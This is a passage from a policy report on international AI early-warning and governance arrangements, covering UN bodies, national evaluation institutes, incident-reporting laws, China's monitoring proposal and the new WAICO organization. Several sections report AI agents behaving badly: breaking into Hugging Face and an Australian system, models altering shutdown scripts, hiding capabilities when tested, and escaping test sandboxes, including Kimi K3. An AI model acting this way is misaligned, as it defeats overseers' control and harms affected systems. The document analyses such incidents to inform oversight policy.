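Governments discuss the Panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations (2026) describes the Dialogue as a place to discuss international cooperation and share best practices. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding decisions. The first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, days before the Hugging Face breach, and the second will be in New York in May 2027.

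Attendance was broad, although the counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Both country counts far exceed the membership of the evaluation network or the G7, and many of these countries take part in no other major forum on AI governance. The recurring themes CADE lists from the co-chairs' summary include the gap between rich and poor countries, computing power, skills, human rights and the protection of children. Governments had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations beforehand.

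The Dialogue contributes to warning indirectly, by giving every government access to the Panel's evidence and a place to propose something stronger. But the Dialogue may not continue. Tanner and colleagues' participants noted that the General Assembly has mandated only one more session, whereas the Panel's members will serve until 2029. Without an extension, the Panel would lose the forum for which it writes its annual report.

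### Joint tests by national institutes

The evaluation network has ten members, not including China, and its purpose is technical. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists the members and describes the network's work as a way to build a shared understanding of how AI systems behave.

The network's members confirmed a new name and mandate in San Diego in December 2025, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports. The new name replaces "safety" with the science of measurement. Britain became the coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, NIST. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would use the network to advocate for US interests and for sound measurement science. The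 narrower mandate has probably helped to keep the United States in the network, but it also moves the network further from emergency work.

The network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025:

- The first, in November 2024, was a trial of joint testing.
- The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as its leaders.
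- The third tested AI agents. According to Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI names nine participants, all the members except the United States.

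The members aimed to improve the tests, not to rule on whether a particular model was safe. This is useful preparation for a warning system, because two institutes that set up the same test differently can get different results from the same model, and governments would then argue about the method while the danger grew. But the network has no duty to issue warnings and no right to see unreleased models. Some members have that access through their own agreements with companies. CAISI, for instance, has evaluation agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Membership does not oblige CAISI to tell the other nine members what it finds.

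### Promises by companies

Under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and to say in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They were to publish a framework explaining this by the Paris summit of February 2025, but not all of them did. The signatories include the Chinese developer Z.ai, so the commitments are one of the few arrangements that cover companies in both the United States and China.

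The thresholds could trigger warnings, since a company would have to notice when a model crossed one, but the commitments set no deadline for telling anyone. Companies agreed to be open with the public except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They would share the more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments. The commitments do not entitle a country without developers, such as Australia, to hear from a company in California.

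The Hiroshima Process, which began under Japan's G7 presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's eleven actions include watching for misuse after release and sharing information about incidents. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models and manage incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Outsiders can compare a company's reported procedures with those of its rivals and with its later conduct.

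The G7 updated the framework in May 2026. The leaders discussed incident sharing at Évian in June, but Tanner and colleagues found that the leaders' texts did not refer to the Hiroshima Process. Governments can learn from the framework how a company says it would handle an incident, but not whether one has happened.

### The OECD's incident work and the Council of Europe convention

The OECD has done the most to make incident reports comparable. It distinguishes incidents from hazards, and in February 2025 it published a voluntary common reporting framework. The framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for a complete report, so that databases in different countries can exchange records. The OECD's automated monitor collects events from news coverage, so it is useful for studying trends but slow to give warning. It could not have picked up the Australian intrusion before the prime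 minister announced it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must apply it to their own use of AI, but they can choose other suitable measures for private companies. It excludes national defense and lets states leave out activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights.

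The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. It has many signatories, but a signature alone does not bind a state. The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification looks unlikely under an administration that opposes global rules.

One article requires parties to exchange useful information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that appear in research or in private companies. This is the closest any AI treaty comes to requiring states to tell each other about a danger. But parties must do so only "as appropriate", and the article sets no deadline and doesn't list the events that trigger the duty. The nuclear notification convention, by contrast, defines the accident that a state must report.

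### Legal duties to report incidents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that sets reporting deadlines in days, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. California and New York have set their own deadlines.

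| Law | Event | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | |
| | A person's death | 10 days | |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | |
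| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |

Under the EU code, developers should also provide updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also includes a reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen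 job applicants, but according to Tanner and colleagues, the EU has deferred its rules for these systems by 16 months.

All these deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident. Under the EU code, for example, the countdown begins when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In terms of the timing condition for early warning, the laws limit the time to notify but not the time to detect. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened. If it had then taken five days to report, the report would have come about twelve days after the breach. OpenAI told the public sooner than that.

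The definitions may also leave out the incidents that have caused the most concern. California's law covers loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach probably did not qualify. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The agents in that breach ran partly on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so lawyers could dispute whether the duty applied.

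Even a prompt report goes only to the authorities of the place that passed the law. If the Australian intrusion had met every threshold, OpenAI would have had to report it to EU or Californian authorities, and neither would have had a duty to tell the Australian government. The EU's system is the only arrangement that shares information among 27 countries under one set of rules. Countries outside the EU benefit only if European officials decide to pass a warning on.

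### The problem of pace

The yearly rhythm of the UN's work is fast by diplomatic standards. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each round of assessments and that the biodiversity panel takes about three. AI is changing much faster than either subject. METR, an American organization that measures what AI agents can do, tracks their "time horizon": the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Ten months separate the two sessions of the Global Dialogue. At METR's rate, the growth between them would be:

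*2^(10 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 6.9*

By the time delegates meet in New York, models would thus be able to complete tasks about seven times as long as they could when delegates met in Geneva, for example about seven days' work rather than one day's.

The Panel's July report used an older estimate, a doubling every four to seven months, which would mean growth of 2.7 to 5.7 times over the same ten months. METR's newer figure is above that range, so one of the report's main measurements was out of date within five months of publication. The brief on the Hugging Face breach was much quicker, taking two months, but the horizon would still have grown by almost half in that time.

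The time horizon does not measure danger. METR's tasks are mostly software work, a model that succeeds half the time may be unusable for many jobs, and the trend could slow. Still, people have fewer natural occasions to check on agents that can work alone for longer. A test that is demanding one year may also reveal little the next. The network's joint exercise on agents dates from July 2025, sixteen months before METR's report, and at the current rate the horizon would have doubled more than four times since.

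Some arrangements go out of date more slowly. A duty to report a dangerous event within five days will work equally well for next year's models if the definition of a dangerous event is broad enough. Annual reports are more useful for explaining how risks arise than for identifying which current systems are dangerous.

### What the warning chain still lacks

Existing bodies contribute mainly to the first and last steps of a warning system, signals and review, and leave the steps in between largely to individual governments and companies. Even at the first step, no international body continuously receives evidence from inside the companies that build frontier models, and none has a general right to information about models still under research. The EU's AI Office comes closest, but its powers depend on the European market.

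No international body has a mandate for triage either, so while the OECD can record an incident in a standard format, nobody is charged with deciding which incidents other countries need to hear about at once. If two governments disagree about what happened, they cannot call on international investigators with a right to see the developer's logs. The evaluation network has people with the necessary skills, but its members have given it no such role.

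The clearest gap is in notification. No state has a specific duty to warn another about a dangerous AI system, and no AI body keeps a list of contacts who will answer at any hour. Part of a solution exists in cybersecurity, where the UN has run a directory of government contacts for serious incidents since May 2024. More than 100 states have joined. Only governments can use the directory, so OpenAI could not have used it to reach Australia. The US government could have done so if it had known about the intrusion and chosen to share the information.

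No institution can coordinate a global response. The European Commission can restrict a model in the EU, but nobody can require a company to act to protect users in every country. After an incident, the Panel can review what happened, as it did in September. But its mandate is to analyze existing research and it cannot demand records, so its account of any future incident will depend on how much the company involved is willing, or legally obliged, to disclose.

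## China's proposal for monitoring, early warning and emergency response

Since April 2025, Chinese leaders have called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Chinese officials use these terms both for a system inside China, parts of which already exist, and for cooperation between states, which they have described only in outline. The international proposal covers several steps that existing bodies leave to individual governments and companies.

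### How the formula developed

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many of the relevant statements. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it had a reason to pick the most encouraging passages.

| Date | Text | Whom it addresses | What it asks for |
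|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Ambassador Zhang Jun's statement to the UN Security Council | The world | "Effective risk warning and response mechanisms" |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | The world | Testing and management graded by risk; UN talks on an institution to govern AI |
| April 2025 | President Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo | China | Systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" |
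| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | The world | A widely recognized safety framework, with shared threat information and emergency response mechanisms |
| June 2026 | White paper on global governance | The world | Regulatory cooperation on AI, as an official explained at its launch |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Both | The 2025 formula, with laws and regulations added, and a global framework based on consensus |
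| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Mainly China | The same formula, within a principle on preventing loss of control |

Zhang Jun's statement is the clearest international version of the proposal, because he asked "the international community" to set up the mechanisms. He also wanted AI systems to be tested throughout their lives and people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He spoke more than three months before the Bletchley summit. The Initiative that followed in October supported UN discussions on a new institution to "coordinate efforts to address major issues".

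In 2025, China's leaders applied the idea to domestic policy. Xi's April remarks concerned China's own systems. He made them at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body of about two dozen people, where he sets directions for officials. Zhang and colleagues place the remarks among several domestic measures. In February, the government had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its National Emergency Response Plan. In a later white paper on national security, it promised "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for technologies such as AI. It had recommended much the same to other countries in the 2023 Initiative. Because officials reuse phrases in domestic and foreign policy with little change, readers have to check each time who is supposed to act.

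The white paper of June 2026 described China's approach to global governance in general. At its launch, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the state planning agency, said China would "explore" regulatory cooperation on AI to prevent safety risks jointly (Zhou Yifei, 2026, *China will explore regulatory cooperation on AI*). He did not say what the cooperation would involve. Most of his remarks on AI concerned training for developing countries, open technology and opposition to monopolies.

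Xi's Shanghai speech a month later combined the two uses. In *Forum*, a commentary collection from Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that Xi was addressing both the nation and the world. The speech was also his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, though in January he had raised it at a Politburo session about future technologies in general. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the speech to lead to stricter rules at home, with more testing before release and tighter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. Xi's sentence on monitoring and warning does not specify whether each country should build its own system or states should build one together.

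According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 15 September that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. China's deputy ambassador to the UN, Sun Lei, urged caution that month over military AI, which could lead to strategic miscalculation. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House on 24 September, Xi argued for safeguards.

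### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dangers a Chinese monitoring system would watch for. TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, writes China's cybersecurity standards. It prepared the framework with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and published it on 14 September. Earlier editions appeared in September 2024 and 2025.

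The framework sorts risks into three classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Examples are false answers, poisoned training data and stolen weights.
- **Application risks** come from the way people use AI. They include agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people and automated cyberattacks.
- **Secondary risks** are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. This class also includes the possibility that AI escapes human control.

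Regulators and companies are then supposed to grade a risk by where the system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, and to choose safeguards to match. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards office in China, dates these grading principles to the 2025 edition. The principles suit products already on the market better than models under research. A prototype with no customers, such as the one that partly powered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, would rank low on scale however dangerous it was. Its grade would therefore depend heavily on how assessors judged its intelligence.

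The 2026 edition devotes much more space to agents. It lists dangers in their permissions, planning, stored memory and the outside tools they use, and an appendix sets out a way to manage them. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, attributed the change to models moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so that what they do in software now has effects in the physical world.

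The treatment of loss of control has also changed with each edition. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power. The Straits Times reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that in 2025 the drafters added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said on the CAC's website that the aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. China Daily quoted him calling this a "major leap".

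By 2026 the framework included a box of actual cases. It describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, others that hid their capabilities once they recognized a test, and one that escaped an isolated test environment and broke into outside systems to improve its score. The last case matches the Hugging Face breach, although the box names no company. The framework also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a computer system, and that the worst cases could cause large cyber incidents without warning. The Australian intrusion was a mild example of such an attack.

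In its principle on loss of control, TC260 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The preceding sentence is about international consensus, so it is unclear whether TC260 means a system for China alone. The principle includes no deadline for warnings and no designated office to receive them. The 2024 edition was a little more practical, with proposals for companies to share information about AI threats and for emergency plans and drills.

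According to state media, the new framework says government departments should concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment, while companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal and keep emergency procedures for finding and fixing faults. In China National Radio's *What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 focuses on* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft the framework, described three layers of testing, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical center, acknowledged in the same piece that China still lacked enough routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

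### What binds and what only advises

The framework creates no legal duties. China has binding rules on AI and cybersecurity, but officials have written about catastrophic risk mostly in non-binding documents.

| Instrument | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Registration and a security assessment before many public services can launch | Binding |
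| Rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, November 2025 | Network operators report serious incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure | Binding |
| Cybersecurity Law, revised October 2025 | Support for AI risk monitoring, assessment and oversight | A law, but the revision adds no new duties for AI developers |
| Security standard for generative AI, April 2025 | Test criteria for 31 kinds of risk | Recommended |
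| Emergency response guide for generative AI, September 2025 | Ten types of incident, four levels of severity, automated monitoring of what goes into and comes out of a model | Advice |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behavior; users keep the final decision | Official guidelines |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Risk classes, grading and recommended safeguards | Advice |

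Non-binding guidance can have more influence in China than its legal status implies. Wen called the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing companies. The recommended standard also provides concrete test criteria for the binding security assessment, so a developer who ignored it would find it harder to get a product approved.

Still, the binding rules were mainly written for other problems. The 2023 measures require a provider to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. They apply only to services for the public in China, so a company can develop a dangerous model for internal use without passing the assessment. The rules on cybersecurity incidents set very short reporting deadlines by international standards (California allows 15 days for most AI incidents), but only whoever runs the affected network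 has to report. A Chinese laboratory that briefly lost control of an AI agent, without serious damage to a network, would probably not have to report it.

The emergency guide comes closest to turning the formula into a procedure. It explains how providers of generative AI should prepare for, watch for, respond to and review incidents. However, the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out, so it would prepare providers better for a hacked chatbot than for a model copying itself to other machines.

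Two voluntary schemes, which no regulator enforces, cover more of the severe dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines", meant as early warnings, and "red lines" for abilities such as cyberattack and help with biological weapons. A model near a yellow line needs extra protection and oversight before its developer continues, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to test models before release and throughout their use, and five more signed an updated version of these commitments in 2025.

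According to Concordia AI, the Chinese government added AI provisions to existing laws up to late 2025 instead of passing a separate AI law. Broader legislation may follow, as Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, said at a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into it.

### Who would monitor, share and respond internationally

Monitoring, early warning and emergency response can work within China because the state has authority over AI companies. Regulators can demand information, refuse a registration or restrict a product, as they did when they restricted the agent OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises. No one has that authority internationally, so an international version needs rules that the domestic one does not.

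Chinese officials have pointed to more than one possible operator. The foreign ministry calls the United Nations the "main channel" for AI governance. In November 2025, a report at the World Internet Conference, an event with close ties to the Chinese government, proposed a UN-centered framework for managing frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. However, Framework 3.0 names WAICO, the new organization in Shanghai, as an authoritative and open platform for cooperation on AI safety. The two could divide the work, but governments need to know which one to contact with an urgent warning, and the proposal gives neither of them that role.

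The 2025 Action Plan's strongest provision on data is its call to share threat information, a term it does not define. A government would risk little by passing on a notice that criminals are using a certain model for fraud, but sharing the results of dangerous-capability tests would show a rival how advanced the country's own models are. Records from inside a laboratory, which investigators need to confirm an incident, are even more sensitive.

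Chinese law also restricts sharing. Since 2021, makers of software and other network products have had to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The law also bars anyone from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organization other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory whose model found a flaw in an American company's software could therefore tell that company, but not a foreign government or an international warning center. Beijing would have to warn them itself or create an exception. The United States is also guarded about sharing, and told Britain about the encryption weaknesses through classified channels.

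Under the 2023 Initiative, an international institution would "coordinate" response efforts, which is a much weaker power than ordering a company to suspend a model. A separate initiative on AI agents, which the CAC released around the time of Xi's Shanghai speech, has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, cites this section as part of China's appeal to countries outside the West. The section also suggests that each government would make the decisions about its own companies. The proposal could still be useful with that limit, since the World Health Organization (WHO) cannot order a country to act either and its alerts still have value. But the Chinese proposal lacks WHO's contact points, deadlines and test for which events count.

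In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, bypassed the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, The Straits Times reported. British officials then had information about a Chinese model that other users might have needed. China's proposal does not specify whom in Beijing they should inform or how soon, and it does not require Moonshot to explain what happened. China would face the same gaps if an American AI agent broke into one of its government portals.

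### China's motives

Foreign analysts disagree about whether China wants the system it has proposed or mainly wants the credit for proposing it. This matters to other governments because they would have to share sensitive information before they could find out which is true.

The best evidence that China takes the risk seriously is in texts that officials wrote for a domestic audience. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to put AI in its national emergency plan, or to have its standards body describe models that deceive their testers. Some of the pressure to act seems to come from scientists. Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, three prominent Chinese experts, joined an international call for AI "emergency preparedness" in September 2024, seven months before Xi used similar words at the Politburo. Yao and Xue are also among the leaders of the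 China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, thought a recent speech by Xi suggested that this group was influencing the leadership. The timing is consistent with that view but does not prove that the experts persuaded him.

China also has a self-interested reason to want warnings. On 13 September 2026, its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. China, like Australia, cannot inspect those models before release. Requiring developers to report dangerous abilities would help China, but it would also reveal to China how far its main competitor had got. American officials could refuse such a requirement for that reason even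 if they believed Chen's concern was sincere.

In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers an explanation for the change in tone. She writes that decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models were well behind, but pay more attention now that those models are approaching the frontier. They also see, she adds, that a country seeking global leadership has to address concerns that others share. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

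Skeptics give more weight to how China has behaved in negotiations. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that the only round of official AI talks with the Biden administration, in Geneva in 2024, produced no meaningful progress, and that foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), one China specialist said Beijing had used those meetings mainly to gather information about the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, said the two countries would have to cooperate eventually but called China's willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments "low". However, a single round of talks is weak evidence, and it preceded most of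 the domestic measures.

The critics that ChinaFile describes also expect China to use safety talks as cover for complaints about American export controls, which limit its access to advanced chips. Framework 3.0 gives them some support, since TC260 lists among AI's inherent risks the danger that "certain countries" will use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. Losing a supplier can make a system less safe, for example if security updates stop. But a government that accepted this list as the basis for a common warning system would also be accepting that American trade policy is an AI safety problem.

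China's support for open-weight models complicates its plans for emergency response. Chinese companies have won users around the world by publishing their models' weights, and Schaefer argues that this gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Xi called for early warning and renewed his support for open-source AI in the same speech. Yet Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from an open model and that no one can fix every copy. It also makes the fair criticism that outsiders can hardly audit closed models. An emergency response that relies on withdrawing a model will not work for many of China's most popular models, and China has not said what it would do if one of them proved dangerous.

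Media reports in the summer suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some of these models. Arcesati warns against taking that as proof that Beijing is concerned about safety, because the government also worries about losing valuable technology. Similarly, she notes that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic suppliers. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, he may mean something broader than preventing misalignment, the concern that dominates Western safety debates. A joint warning system would need a narrower definition of control, or the two sides would send alerts about different things.

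Many Chinese experts find it odd that Americans question China's commitment to AI safety. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, reports their view that China has built a fairly comprehensive system of AI rules while the United States lacks even a basic federal one. The comparison is reasonable for products on the market, which need approval before launch in China. It is weaker for frontier risks, because California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic dangers, while China so far only recommends that developers prepare for such dangers.

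The evidence that China is concerned about the risk is stronger than the evidence that it has a detailed plan to coordinate with others. A participant in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly said that before Mythos appeared, safety had risen far up the government's agenda but officials had not made up their minds about it. Xi's speech and the new framework suggest that officials have since moved further on loss of control, at least in what they say. They could put this into practice without a treaty or American consent by requiring Chinese laboratories to report a loss of control during research and by naming an office that foreign governments can contact about a Chinese model.

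## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's proposed institution for international cooperation on AI, and Framework 3.0 describes it as a platform for work on safety. But its founding agreement gives it no task in monitoring, incident reporting or emergency response. It can coordinate technical standards, but the agreement does not single out safety standards. It will mainly help developing countries obtain AI technology and the skills to use it.

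### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented it as a response to developing countries' calls to narrow the digital divide. President Xi took up the proposal on 1 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. Tanner and colleagues point out that the United States skipped the leaders' meeting there, which left China more room to present itself as the champion of multilateral cooperation on AI.

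In June 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that preparations were speeding up and that all countries were welcome, the Chinese business newspaper Yicai reported. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country formally announced it would join before the signing. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, less than a year after Li's proposal. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Xi announced the new organization the next day, in the speech in which he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

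### The members

Ten of the 29 original signatories are African and twelve are Asian, apparently not counting China. The rest are from Europe and Latin America, and none is in the G7. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. The table names 16 of the original 29 and the eight that signed at the end of July.

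| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 (selection) | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

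The RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, names the Central Asian members in its notice *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Esther Dweck, the minister responsible for public services, represented Brazil at the ceremony, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

Several members have not chosen sides. Kazakhstan joined WAICO and also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for an international institution. It had already joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, in June. Kenya belongs to the evaluation network, alongside the United States and Britain, and Kenya and Brazil took part in this year's G7 discussions as guests. These countries seem to treat WAICO as one more source of technology and influence. They could also carry information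 between groups that do not otherwise meet, although nothing obliges Kenya to share information between WAICO and the evaluation network.

### Aims and functions

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets four aims: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to address AI's risks together while promoting safe and trustworthy systems. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

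1. running a platform that matches members' needs with what other members can supply
2. cooperating on capacity-building, which covers skills, institutions and infrastructure
3. coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing best practices
4. cooperating on science and technology and supporting open-source AI
5. promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work
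6. cooperating with other international organizations

None of these functions requires members to watch for dangerous systems, report incidents or help in an emergency. The fourth aim, on risk, is broad enough to cover such work, but it does not specify what governments should report, to whom or by when. The third function comes closest, since members could use it to agree on a common format for incident reports or on methods for testing models, much as the OECD and the evaluation network have done.

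WAICO could take on more later because the agreement lets its governing council set up subsidiary bodies. Members could probably create a technical committee or a list of emergency contacts without renegotiating the treaty, but a binding duty to report incidents would most likely need an amendment or a separate agreement. China's formula on early warning already includes wording for a body with such functions, but China either failed to get that wording into the agreement or did not try.

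China's stated plans also give little reason to expect an early move in that direction. Three days after the signing, Xinhua reported the organization's three priorities: building capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation; matching supply and demand so that members can apply AI across their economies; and supporting the UN's role and its development goals. Xinhua also said membership would not bring "unnecessary constraints" on any country's AI development. That makes joining easier, but an early-warning system needs some constraints, because governments and companies have to disclose information they would rather keep private.

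### Decisions and money

WAICO will have two organs, a council of all the members and a secretariat. The council meets in plenary session every year and elects a chairperson, taking fair geographical spread into account. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the council to make decisions. It tries to decide by consensus, but if every effort to reach consensus fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

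These rules allow fairly small groups to decide. If every member present votes, the minimum numbers are:

| Members | Needed for a valid session | Votes needed at such a session |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

With 38 members, a decision could therefore pass with 18 votes, fewer than half of the membership. Magliveras gives slightly lower figures, 13 votes for an organization of 29 members and one vote for an organization of three, but these are correct only if a member who is present abstains.

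WAICO could begin with only three members, because the agreement enters into force after three ratifications. Magliveras warns that it could then start work as little more than a bilateral arrangement. If China and Russia were two of the three, they could outvote the third. The first members would also have unusual influence, since the council still has to adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations and decide how much each member pays. However, the low threshold lets the organization start without waiting for dozens of parliaments. Magliveras found that the Council of Europe's AI convention, which has a higher threshold, still had no ratifications in August 2026.

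Any state can apply to join without meeting particular criteria, but the council must approve the application. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but must still pay what it owes. The agreement bases annual contributions on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, and allows adjustments for a country's level of development and ability to pay. The Postal Union has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries, so poor members of WAICO should pay little.

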